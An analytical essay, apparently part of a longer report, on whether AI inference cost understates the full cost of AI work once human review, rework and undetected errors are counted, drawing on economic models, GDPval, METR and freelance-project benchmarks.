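A company can treat people and models alike without checking them the same amount. It can check the work of either whenever a check saves more than it costs. In the contract example, reviewing the lawyer's summaries and redoing the rejected ones costs $55 per summary and removes five errors per hundred summaries, which saves $50 per summary at $1,000 an error. Doing the same for the model costs $162 per summary and removes 24 errors per hundred, which saves $240. The company should therefore check the model's summaries but not the lawyer's, which lowers the cost of the lawyer's route from $400 to $395 per summary.

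With these invented numbers, reviewing the model's work saves money if an error costs more than $675, while the threshold for reviewing the lawyer's work is $1,100. If an error costs between those two amounts, it is correct to count the cost of review only for the AI, as long as the lawyer's total includes the cost of the seven errors in a hundred that go uncaught without review.

Employers tend to check people less as they get to know them. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer. Part of that early review is teaching. Of 44 developers surveyed about a recent change, only two said reviewers had found a bug. A junior who learns from a comment needs fewer the next year, so some of R_H is an investment in later work. A model usually repeats the mistake unless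 someone adds the correction to its instructions or the provider retrains it.

Some of the trust in experienced people may be misplaced. Panko cites research in which error rates hardly fell after the first six months in a job, and novices made at most about twice as many errors as experienced staff. Companies also don't reliably check high-stakes work more carefully. Powell and colleagues found a nearly perfect spreadsheet for scheduling medical staff, where a mistake would have done little harm, and error-prone ones that a financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions. When a company skips a check only because of familiarity, R_H falls and e_H L rises, often without anyone noticing.

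A company can also establish a model's track record cheaply. Suppose auditors who miss nothing check 300 randomly chosen summaries by one model and all of them are right. The company can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At $90 a check, the audit costs $27,000, or $2.70 for each of 10,000 summaries. A lawyer who needs three hours per summary writes about 600 a year, so auditing 300 at $40 each would add $20 per summary when spread over a year's work. The example model, which gets 30% wrong, would probably fail within the first few checks, so only a much better model can save money this way. The result also applies only to that version of the model and to contracts like those in the sample.

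The same uniformity makes faults repeat. A model that misreads one kind of notice clause is likely to misread it in hundreds of contracts, whereas twenty lawyers would mostly make different mistakes. Even at the same average error rate, 500 missed deadlines in one month may be much harder for a company to survive than 500 spread over ten years. But once someone discovers the model's fault, the company knows which contracts to search, which it would not know for scattered human mistakes.

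Shared faults also limit what a company gains by having one copy of a model review another. A developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues expected this to fail because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". The developer's comment is a concern rather than a measured result, and people share blind spots too. In one of Panko's experiments, individual inspectors caught 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three caught 83%. If the inspectors' misses had been independent, teams of three would have caught 95%. They fell short most likely because some errors are hard for everybody to catch.

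Professionals have something to lose, which seems to be the difference from AI that is least likely to go away. A lawyer who makes a bad enough mistake can lose a job, a reputation or a licence that took years to earn. This risk works like a bond in Jensen and Meckling's sense, because it gives the lawyer a reason to be careful and the client some reassurance without having to check the work. The lawyer's price includes that reassurance. A model has no career at stake, so the reassurance has to come from a vendor that accepts liability or a person who signs off the work and will want time to read it first. Comparing M with H therefore compares a draft alone with a draft that someone takes responsibility for.

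The wage leaves out benefits and routine management, but these make little difference to which route is cheaper as long as the analyst prices every human hour in the same way. Review doesn't affect the dollar saving if every piece of work gets the same check, whoever produced it. The saving does depend on the cost of extra errors, the additional checks they justify, and finding someone to answer for the result.

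Review time that is the same for AI and human work cancels out of a per-task comparison, but it can still become a constraint as the number of tasks grows. The median developer at Google wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, spending very roughly 40 minutes on each review. If AI let everyone write ten times as many changes of the same size, reviewing them at that pace would take each developer about 27 hours a week. In a survey by Dorner and colleagues, 47% of developers expected to spend more time on review in five years, and 23% expected to spend less.

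## Economic theory: when cheap output is cheap labour

Economists who study automation routinely compare a machine's cost with a wage. They divide production into tasks and assume that firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a typical model of this kind, in which people can do every task and capital can do only the automated ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any work a person can.

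If an hour of machine time costs r and yields a units of output, and an hour of labour costs W and yields b units, the firm uses the machine when

r / a < W / b

A scanner that costs $6 an hour and reads 300 invoices an hour costs 2 cents per invoice. A clerk who costs $24 an hour and reads 60 costs 40 cents per invoice, so an employer choosing by cost per invoice would use the scanner. People who compare inference cost with a wage are applying the same rule to AI and human labour.

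That works only if a unit means the same on both sides, so an invoice the scanner misreads doesn't count as one. M must also cover everything that goes into the machine's unit, so either nobody has to instruct the AI, check its output or repair it, or this work costs the same by either route. Set-up costs must be small once the firm spreads them over all the work, and the firm must be able to buy as much inference as it wants at the quoted price.

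For cheap output to be cheap labour, handing one task to AI must also leave the cost of the other tasks unchanged. Korinek and Suh assume that work divides into "unchanging atomistic tasks", which rules out any effect on the other tasks. But a lawyer who summarises a contract has also read it and can answer the manager's questions about it. If AI writes the summary, someone may have to read the contract later to answer them.

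### Wages bounded by the cost of compute

The best theoretical case for the comparison comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, who assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power then grows without limit. Every kind of work can use people, computers or both, and the amount that gets done is

X = T + Q / α

where T is human time, Q is the computing power devoted to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human time. The plus sign means that the two are interchangeable.

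Suppose the compute that replaces an hour of a translator's time costs $3. Nobody will pay the translator $40 an hour for work that $3 of compute can do. An employer who offered $1 would be outbid, because an hour of the translator's time saves $3 of compute. The wage therefore settles at $3. Restrepo shows that in the long run this happens to everyone who competes with AI, and that people whose work firms leave to humans earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them. Wages stay above zero, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

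In this theory, work that $3 of compute can replicate won't pay $300 for long. If it still does, either the market hasn't adjusted yet or the $3 doesn't buy everything that the $300 does. The $3 price may also change, because the price of compute in Restrepo's model depends on what else the compute could produce. If other uses become more valuable, the price rises, and the limit on wages rises too.

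Restrepo also assumes that AI systems "do not require human input, guidance, or effort", so checking adds no cost unless one treats it as another kind of work that computers do. He argues that enough compute can make up for any shortcoming of the AI, and this extra compute makes α larger. The limit on a doctor's wage is therefore the cost of all the computation needed for a diagnosis as reliable as the doctor's, which may be far higher than the price of one draft diagnosis.

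*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies the theory for physical work, which can take much more computing power than mathematics or logic. It says Restrepo assumes the same automation cost for all tasks, though his α already varies from task to task. In the modified version, labour's share of income is protected indefinitely if compute can't replace people at all in some essential physical work, or if the supply of compute stops growing. The need for human checking could have the same effect. If the law required a human signature on every medical report, no amount of compute could replace the signatory, and the cost of compute would not limit that person's wage.

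Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, that computing power may not keep growing as he assumes, and that automation can be possible long before it is profitable. They cite the 2024 MIT study of vision-based work, which estimated that human labour would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Since a cost that halves every year falls a thousandfold in ten years, the AI must have started out far more expensive than people on some of those tasks.

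Another of their examples is now out of date. In August 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, was 16%, against a human average of 62%. Thompson and colleagues thought AI might need many orders of magnitude more compute to overtake people on tasks like these. AI scores have since passed the human average.

A steady fall in M could also have little effect on wages for years and then a large one. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital. Once automation passes a threshold, they fall sharply to what capital earns, even though some tasks still need people.

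### A theory built around checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give checking a cost of its own. Every task in their model has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback latency / experience

Difficulty depends on how much someone would have to measure to get the task right. Knowledge includes public knowledge and a firm's own data. Feedback latency is the time it takes to find out whether an output is good, and it ranges from milliseconds for a program that won't compile to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost to verify because an expert can often foresee a result that other people have to wait for.

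A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than a budget, the most the firm is willing to pay for safety on that task. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The invented numbers below describe an economy with 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 30 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 30 tasks |
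| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 20 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 20 tasks |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions, here 30%. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify, or 60% − 50% = 10%. The gap is smaller than the runaway risk zone because the 20 artisan tasks offset part of that zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and that the danger comes from the tasks in the runaway risk zone.

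As computing power grows, every task eventually becomes cheap to automate. Verification depends on human experience. Catalini and colleagues expect that experience to shrink, because people gain it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Simulated practice can replace some of that work. Hiring better experts may not help, because an expert who checks twice as fast costs more per check if pay rises faster than experience. Catalini and colleagues therefore predict that firms will use more and more AI output that nobody has verified.

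To apply the formula to two tasks, suppose AI can do either for $3, a person would charge $300, and checkers earn $100 an hour and have an experience of 10 on some scale. The first task is fixing a software bug. Automatic tests show within half an hour whether the fix works, so verifying it costs $100 × 0.5 / 10 = $5. That is well within a budget of $50, so the task is in the safe zone. The second task is recommending a supplier. It takes a year, or about 2,000 working hours, to find out whether the supplier is any good, so verifying the recommendation costs $100 × 2,000 / 10 = $20,000. That is far above a budget of $1,000, so the task is in the runaway zone.

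But no company would pay anyone $20,000 to wait for a supplier's delivery record. An experienced buyer might spend four hours checking references and accounts, which costs $400. That $400 is R, and the chance that the supplier still turns out badly belongs in eL. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the checking may be quick, and describe latency as the "duration of liability". A wage is a poor measure of liability, though, because one person can be responsible for hundreds of decisions at once. The formula also gives $20,000 whether the supplier makes paper clips or jet engines, because the size of the possible loss affects only the budget.

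Slow feedback matters more because it lets mistakes accumulate. If a company follows 100 AI recommendations a month and each takes a year to show results, it will have followed about 1,200 before it learns how the first one turned out. If the recommendations share a flaw, the company could repeat the same mistake about 1,200 times before discovering it.

The two conditions are also weaker than a cost comparison because they test each cost separately. Suppose an AI draft costs $3, a review costs $350, the budget is $1,000 and a person charges $300 for the task. The task is in the safe zone, but using AI costs $353 before any corrections, which is more than the person charges. The zones show whether a firm could afford to check AI work, but the firm still has to add up the costs to see whether AI saves money.

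The claim that verification will stay scarce is partly true by definition. In this theory, once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes a test for it, it counts as execution, not verification. The checks that still count as verification are those nobody has managed to automate, so they need people. The theory doesn't predict how many of these will remain. The label doesn't affect a firm's accounts. Automating a check replaces part of R with the cost of writing the test, which belongs in K, and a small cost for running it.

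Verification can also get cheaper, even if it is still needed. Catalini and colleagues list ways to reduce checking time, although MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about their theory, describes it as "fixed by biology". Better monitoring reveals failures sooner, and tamper-proof records show which data and tools an AI system used. Some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check even if they were hard to find. Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic about using AI to check AI, since the two may share blind spots. They assume a large penalty for this in their model, and measuring its real size would require experiments on AI checkers.

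### When a check is worth its cost

A firm doesn't have to check everything it can afford to check. As before, p is the chance that an output is right and φ the chance that a review catches a wrong one. If nobody checks, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If someone does, the firm pays R, redoes the errors that the reviewer catches and still loses L on the rest. The check is worth doing when

(1 − p)φ(L − H) > R

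The left side is the expected loss the check prevents, minus the cost of repairs. For the contract summaries, the rule gives the same threshold calculated earlier, $675 per error.

Under this rule, it is usually not worth reviewing every output, because an undetected error costs more in some outputs than in others. Suppose a firm has 1,000 contract summaries. An undetected error costs $5,000 in 100 of them and $300 in the other 900, and the firm can tell which are which. The error rate, detection rate and costs of review and rework are the same as before.

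| Policy | Reviews | Redoing rejected work | Undetected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | $0 | $0 | $231,000 | $231,000 |
| Check all | $90,000 | $72,000 | $46,200 | $208,200 |
| Check the 100 important ones | $9,000 | $7,200 | $111,000 | $127,200 |

Checking only the important summaries costs 39% less than checking all of them, even though more errors get through.

If all the outputs look alike and carry the same stakes, then under the rule the firm checks all of them or none, depending on the error rate. At $1,000 per error, checking the summaries breaks even at an error rate of 16%. A firm that doesn't know its error rate can audit a random sample, and a small one may be enough to decide. Out of 50 summaries, the reviewer would reject about 12 if 30% were wrong and about 2 if 5% were. If the sample looks good, the firm can keep checking a few summaries a month in case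 the AI or the contracts change.

Sampling works badly for rare but very expensive errors. If one output in 1,000 contains an error that costs $1 million, the expected loss is $1,000 per output, and reviewing every output is worth up to about $800 each if the review catches 80% of such errors. A random sample of 50 outputs would contain no such error about 95% of the time.

Catalini and colleagues also arrive at sampling, but for a different reason. They argue that there are too few expert reviewers to check a rapidly growing volume of AI work, so firms will have to ration reviewers' time whatever the rule requires. The cost of a review then includes the loss that the reviewer could have prevented by checking something else.

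The inspection rule also puts a limit on how misleading inference cost can be. A firm that checks only when it pays to do so never spends more on reviews, repairs and undetected errors combined than it would lose by checking nothing, so

C ≤ M + (1 − p)L + K

If 2% of summaries are wrong and an error costs $300, the middle term is at most $6. Excluding K, the full cost is then at most $9, against $300 for the lawyer, so comparing M with H gives nearly the right dollar saving. Even in this case, the ratio of the lawyer's cost to the AI's may fall from 100 to about 33.

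The limit covers only losses that the firm bears. If customers bear half the cost of each error, the firm has no reason to review the summaries until an error costs $1,350 in total. The firm's accounts can then show a large saving that comes partly at its customers' expense. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check too little because others bear some of the losses, and also because each firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that benefit other firms.

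### Why reviewers may not review

Even a firm that wants careful reviews may not get them. Fahn and Li argue that, with AI, how a piece of work looks no longer shows how much thought went into it. A sloppy memo used to look sloppy, but AI can make a memo fluent and well organised even when its claims are wrong. Checking them takes time, and nobody sees the effort. Employers reward the documents people produce, so a reviewer who approves a polished draft unread gets the same credit as one who spends an hour on it.

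Reviewers have more reason to skip careful review as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer would give up $50 to avoid the effort of a careful review, and the employer traces half of all missed errors back to the reviewer, who then loses a $2,000 bonus. If 30% of drafts are wrong and a careful review catches 80% of those errors, being careful saves the reviewer an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $240 per draft. If only 1% are wrong, it saves $8, which is less than $50, so the reviewer stops reading. Careful reviews may still be worth buying for the firm. If each costs $90, they are worthwhile at a 1% error rate whenever an error costs more than $90 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $11,250. Firms are therefore most likely to pay for careful reviews they don't get when errors are rare and expensive.

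According to Fahn and Li, adding an automatic first check can make matters worse, because people look less carefully when they believe the system has already checked. They refer to research on algorithm-assisted evaluation but give no figures, so their essay is better evidence of the problem's existence than of its size. Their one concrete case is a 237-page report by Deloitte Australia for the Australian government, which cited nonexistent papers. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

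They suggest that a firm redesign the process so that people agree on specifications and tests before AI does the work, which leaves less to judge afterwards. They also suggest promoting people for catching subtle errors. Another possibility is to slip drafts with known errors into the pile. If a tenth of the drafts were planted and the employer noticed every planted error that a reviewer missed, being careful would save the reviewer an average of at least another $160 per draft, more than the $50 of effort it takes.

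### Two models that price risk and supervision

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, add risk to the task-assignment rule. A firm should move a task from a person to AI only if

AI cost + λ × AI risk < human cost + λ × human risk

where λ converts risk into money. AI risk is a weighted sum of unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation, and human risk includes mistakes, absence and people leaving. If AI costs $3 and a person $300, the person keeps the job when the AI's additional risk is worth more than $297 to the firm.

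The inequality is correct but close to an accounting identity, because Banerjee and colleagues take the risks and their weights as given. They don't model monitoring, so a firm can't use the theory to decide how much review to buy or to estimate how much that review would reduce the risk. The theory also treats cost as proportional to each worker's share of a task, so the cheapest worker, human or AI, should do all of it unless costs tie or there is an outside requirement. It therefore hardly accounts for the most common arrangement, in which AI writes a draft and a person checks it because the combination is cheaper than either alone.

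Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, models that arrangement by simulating software teams week by week over two years. Developers and AI agents add features, introduce bugs, and find and fix some of them. Any bug that remains at a release costs the company money. For each of 432 scenarios, Herbold uses a search program to look for the team with the lowest total cost per feature, counting salaries, tokens and these remaining bugs, and compares it with the best team that has no agents.

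Herbold based the token prices of his first three types of agent on Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The fourth, pessimistic type has the abilities of the weakest agent but costs ten times as much as the strongest. His mid-level developer earns $150,000 a year and needs two hours per feature, so each feature costs about $144 in labour.

| Agents | Tokens per feature | Share of developer's cost | Bugs per feature | Scenarios where the team with agents was cheaper |
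|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | $2.28 | 1.6% | 0.20 | 55.6% |
| Medium capability | $3.80 | 2.6% | 0.05 | 87.7% |
| High capability | $7.60 | 5.3% | 0.03 | 98.8% |
| Pessimistic | $76.00 | 53% | 0.20 | 44.4% |

Judged by inference cost, the low-capability agents are the best buy, at one-sixtieth the cost of a developer. But in the simulation they save money in only slightly more than half of scenarios, while the agents that cost over three times as much almost always save money. Token prices matter surprisingly little. The pessimistic agents cost 33 times as much as the low-capability ones for the same quality of work, yet the share of scenarios in which they save money is only 11 percentage points lower.

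On average, 61% of the agents' budget pays for agents that test code, review it or look for security holes, and 28% pays for agents that write features. In teams with medium- or high-capability agents, the developers typically spend 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs.

Some of Herbold's assumptions favour the agents. He takes their bug rates from a benchmark whose scores probably overstate how well they do on real software, and he assumes that the reviewing agents work without supervision. He also assumes that when they review code a second time, they are as likely to find a bug they missed before as a new one. He found little data to support his assumption that each supervised agent takes 2.5 hours of a developer's week.

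The cost of bugs has a larger influence on the results. In the cheapest setting, a simple web application, Herbold puts a major bug that reaches users at $25,000 and a security bug at $48,000. Weighted by how often each kind occurs in the simulation, the average bug that reaches users costs about $14,400, 100 times what a developer charges for a feature. At these costs, quality was bound to matter more than token prices. The cheap agents would do much better on an internal tool whose bugs only annoy people for an hour.

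## Expert reviews of finished AI work

Whether a cheap AI draft saves money depends mainly on how long an expert takes to check it and how often the expert finds it good enough. Both have to be measured, so researchers have given AI models assignments that professionals had already completed, and paid other professionals to judge the results.

### GDPval's cost estimate

The most detailed cost estimate comes from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its tasks on work from their own careers and supplied a finished version of each. One task, shown on a 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, is to write the concierges of a private golf club in Hawaii an illustrated guide to managing reservations. Graders from the same occupation received the request and unlabelled copies of the model's version and the professional's, and ranked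 the two.

In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues work out the costs for 220 of the tasks. The professionals reported spending an average of 404 minutes on a task, which comes to $361 (H) at the median wages for their occupations. Monitoring software showed that graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they graded it, which comes to $86 (R). GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, did the work for 1/474 of the human cost, or about $0.76 (M). Graders preferred its version 39% of the time, and the appendix uses this win rate as the acceptance rate, w.

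For an expert who tries the model once and redoes whatever fails review, the first three terms of the full-cost formula come to

C₁ = M + R + (1 − w)H = 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307

This is 1.18 times cheaper than the $361 the expert costs alone. The expert can also send a rejected task back to the model, up to n times in all, before giving up on it:

Cₙ = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿ H

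The first part is the cost of one attempt and its review, multiplied by the expected number of attempts. The second is the cost of doing the task by hand, multiplied by the chance that every attempt fails. Allowing two attempts brings GPT-5's cost to $274, and allowing three brings it to $254. As n grows, the cost approaches (M + R) / w, or $222. The expert costs 1.62 times as much. The appendix gives 1.63, presumably because it uses unrounded inputs.

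| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, inference only | Times cheaper, one reviewed try | Times cheaper, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

Inference cost ranks these four models in exactly the wrong order. GPT-4o costs less than a tenth as much to run as GPT-5, but an expert who used it and reviewed its work would spend more than one who worked without it. Similarly, GPT-5 finished its version 90 times faster than the professional, but the whole process was only 1.12 times faster with one try and 1.39 times with repeated tries.

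### The ceiling on savings

An expert who reviews every output costs $86 per task even if inference is free and every output is acceptable. The saving therefore can't exceed

H / R = 361 / 86 ≈ 4.2 times

The ceiling for time is a little lower, at 404 / 109, or 3.7 times. A summary table in the GDPval paper gives a higher average value for the same 220 tasks, $398, which would raise the cost ceiling to 4.6 times. With either value, the cost ceiling is about a hundredth of the inference ratio.

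There is also a minimum acceptance rate. The earlier break-even condition, that M + R be less than wH, here means

w > (M + R) / H = 86.76 / 361 ≈ 24%

The same 24% threshold applies to repeated tries. Below it, each further try adds to the loss, which is why GPT-4o does worse with repeated tries than with one.

These figures all use averages, which probably make repeated tries look cheaper than they are. Suppose GPT-5's 39% came from two equally common kinds of task, one with a win rate of 68% and the other with 10%. An expert who kept retrying both would spend an average of $498 per task, more than the task costs by hand, because the harder ones would need an average of ten attempts each. An expert who could tell the two kinds apart would give the model only the easier tasks and do the rest by hand, spending an average of $244. Win rates in GDPval differ by occupation and sector, and they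 fall steadily as tasks get longer, so a user has some basis for choosing which tasks to give the model.

By the same formula, spending more on inference can save money overall. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, which saved $18 per task in avoided rework. Even if the extra checking had quadrupled the inference cost, it would have added only $2.28.

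### GDPval results since 2025

Win rates have more than doubled from those in the appendix. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on Patwardhan and colleagues' tasks in December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The newer figures may not be strictly comparable with the 39%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. The April figures include ties, but the appendix's 39% counts only wins. Counting ties makes more sense for a cost estimate, because nobody needs to redo work that is as good as an expert's.

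With M and H as they were for GPT-5, the savings at different acceptance rates are:

| Acceptance rate | One try, $86 review | Repeated tries, $86 review | One try, $43 review | Repeated tries, $43 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.37 | 3.22 |
| 70% | 1.85 | 2.91 | 2.37 | 5.77 |
| 85% | 2.56 | 3.54 | 3.69 | 7.01 |
| 100% | 4.16 | 4.16 | 8.25 | 8.25 |

At the better models' 85% acceptance rate, a single reviewed try costs $141 instead of $307, so a firm that dismissed AI drafts in 2025 because they saved only 15% has reason to redo the calculation. Review now accounts for $86 of that $141, or 61%, and inference for about half of 1%. For an expert who keeps retrying, halving the review time saves almost exactly as much as doubling the acceptance rate, provided the faster review catches as many mistakes.

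Newer models often cost more to run, but on tasks this size the extra cost reduces the saving only slightly. If M were $20 instead of $0.76, the inference ratio would fall from 474 to 18, but the saving from one try at 85% would fall only from 2.56 times to 2.25 times.

More recent win rates against professionals are hard to find. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results on a related test, GDPval-AA, as Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were almost level, at 1,748 and 1,760. These ratings don't show what share of outputs a human expert would accept, so they can't replace w in the formula. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published that September, don't include GDPval.

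### How bad the rejected work is

AI work that loses to an experienced professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how serious the failures were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", or unfit for use. The most common rating, at roughly 48%, was "acceptable but subpar". In the remaining 23%, the new grader thought the model's version was better than the professional's.

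A firm that needs usable work, rather than work that beats an expert's, would therefore reject far fewer outputs. If GPT-5 lost on 61% of tasks and 29% of those losses were bad or catastrophic, about 18% of all its outputs were unusable. Setting w, the share of outputs accepted, at 82% instead of 39% lowers the cost of one reviewed try from $307 to about $151 and raises the saving from 1.18 to 2.4 times. Changing the standard affects the saving as much as moving from GPT-5 to the models of 2026.

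Disagreement among graders is another problem for w. Two experts who graded the same work agreed about 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so some of the rework in the formula reflects one reviewer's taste. OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the rate between two experts. However, it was less reliable on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, probably because models tend to grade their own output more highly.

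The kind of failure affects how long a review takes. A reviewer can see broken formatting at a glance, but finding missing content requires knowing what should be there. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons and found factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's outputs, broken formatting in 5.1% and missing content in 5.4%. These counts include only problems graders noticed and wrote down, so the true rate of factual errors could be higher.

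The 4.2-fold ceiling applies only if an expert reviews every output, and the severity ratings can be used to estimate when a firm could save more by skipping review. Suppose a newer model loses on 15% of tasks and its failures are as serious as GPT-5's. About 4.4% of its outputs would then be bad or catastrophic. If each of those cost the firm $1,000, using every output unreviewed would cost about $44 per task, an eightfold saving. If reviewers catch 80% of these outputs, as in the contract example, reviewing everything is worthwhile only when each one would cost the firm more than about $2,800.

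However, an average loss of $1,000 may be far too low when a few of the failures are catastrophic. At the same rates, about one output in 220 would be catastrophic. If each of these cost $100,000, they alone would add about $450 per task, which is more than the expert charges.

### What the estimate leaves out

Some of the omissions from Patwardhan and colleagues' calculation make the model look worse than it is. One is the cost of reviewing human work. If everything the professional produced also got an $86 review, including the tasks redone after the model failed, the human route would cost $447 and one try with GPT-5 about $359. The human route would then cost 1.24 times as much as trying the model first, instead of 1.18 times, and the ceiling on that ratio would rise to 5.2.

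The calculation for repeated tries is also unfavourable to the model. Users learn from a failed attempt, so the next prompt should be better and the next review faster. If the user's corrections raised the acceptance rate to 70% on the second try and halved the review time, the cost of two tries would fall from $274 to $180, half the cost of the expert working alone.

The median wages are another source of error, because professionals with 14 years' experience usually earn more than the median. Correcting this would raise H and R by similar percentages, so the ratios would hardly change, but the dollar savings per task would be larger.

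The most important omission that favours the model is the cost of catastrophic mistakes. GPT-5 made them on about 1.8% of tasks, if the severity ratings hold for all its losses. Having the model try each task once and reviewing its output saves $54 per task. If reviewers missed a fifth of the catastrophic outputs and human experts never produced any, that saving would disappear once a catastrophe cost about $15,000. Courts and insurers deal with mistakes that cost far more.

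The calculation also leaves out the work of explaining the job. GDPval's prompts include the full context, and graders rated 89% of them as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, GPT-5 did worse. A manager who delegates to a model has to write those details down or accept a lower w. An employee who already knows the office needs fewer of them, so explaining the job can cost more with a model.

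The $86 for review could itself be too high or too low. Graders had to read and compare at least two versions, which takes longer than reading one. But they could also see from the professional's version what a good answer looked like. A reviewer at work has no such model answer, so may need more time to judge the work.

### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

Automatic tests can check a program in seconds, which makes them a cheaper way to review software. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, examined how much human work remains after the tests. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The tasks came from METR's earlier trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

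The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers read 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Even the four that had passed the developers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, most of them had poor documentation or formatting, and one didn't do what the task required.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring a submission up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. GDPval's formula treats using the model as a loss when the acceptance rate is zero, because the expert reviews the work and then does the whole task anyway. But by METR's estimate, repairing the agent's code would take 54% as long as writing it from scratch. The agent could therefore save time even though nobody would accept any of its work unchanged, if understanding and reviewing the code took less than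 36 minutes. For submissions that had passed the tests, the limit would be 52 minutes.

A better formula would replace H in the rework term with F, the cost of repairing a rejected draft:

C = M + R + (1 − w)F

If repairing GDPval's rejected work took half as long as redoing it, trying GPT-5 once would be 1.83 times cheaper than using the expert, instead of 1.18 times. The maximum would stay at 4.2 times, because it assumes that every output is acceptable and needs no repair.

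The repair times are rough. METR's researchers made the estimates themselves by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, and the 26-minute figure is based on only four submissions. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so agents may need less help on a small company's internal tools.

In a larger experiment, whose results came out in March 2026, four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Maintainers decide what goes into such projects. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches to solve 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automatic tests to decide whether a fix works.

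The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, the researchers divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

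Some rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions, while others involved code that didn't fix the problem or broke something else. If a firm that relied on tests alone accepted code of the second kind, it would add to e, the rate of undetected errors.

The 68% figure is a reason not to read too much into any single rejection. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to acceptance, so they were often asking for a small change. They also reviewed the code without their usual automatic checks, and the models never got to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The experiment is therefore better evidence that test scores overstate w than that AI-written code needs extensive repair.

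### Whole freelance projects

GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on much larger jobs. It used 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects had taken an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce everything the freelancer had delivered.

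An evaluator compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and scored the agent's from 1 to 3. A 1 meant the agent's work met the brief less well than the freelancer's, or was of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would refuse it. A 2 meant it met the brief as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it, and a 3 meant it was better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but some designs satisfied every item and still fell short of professional standards.

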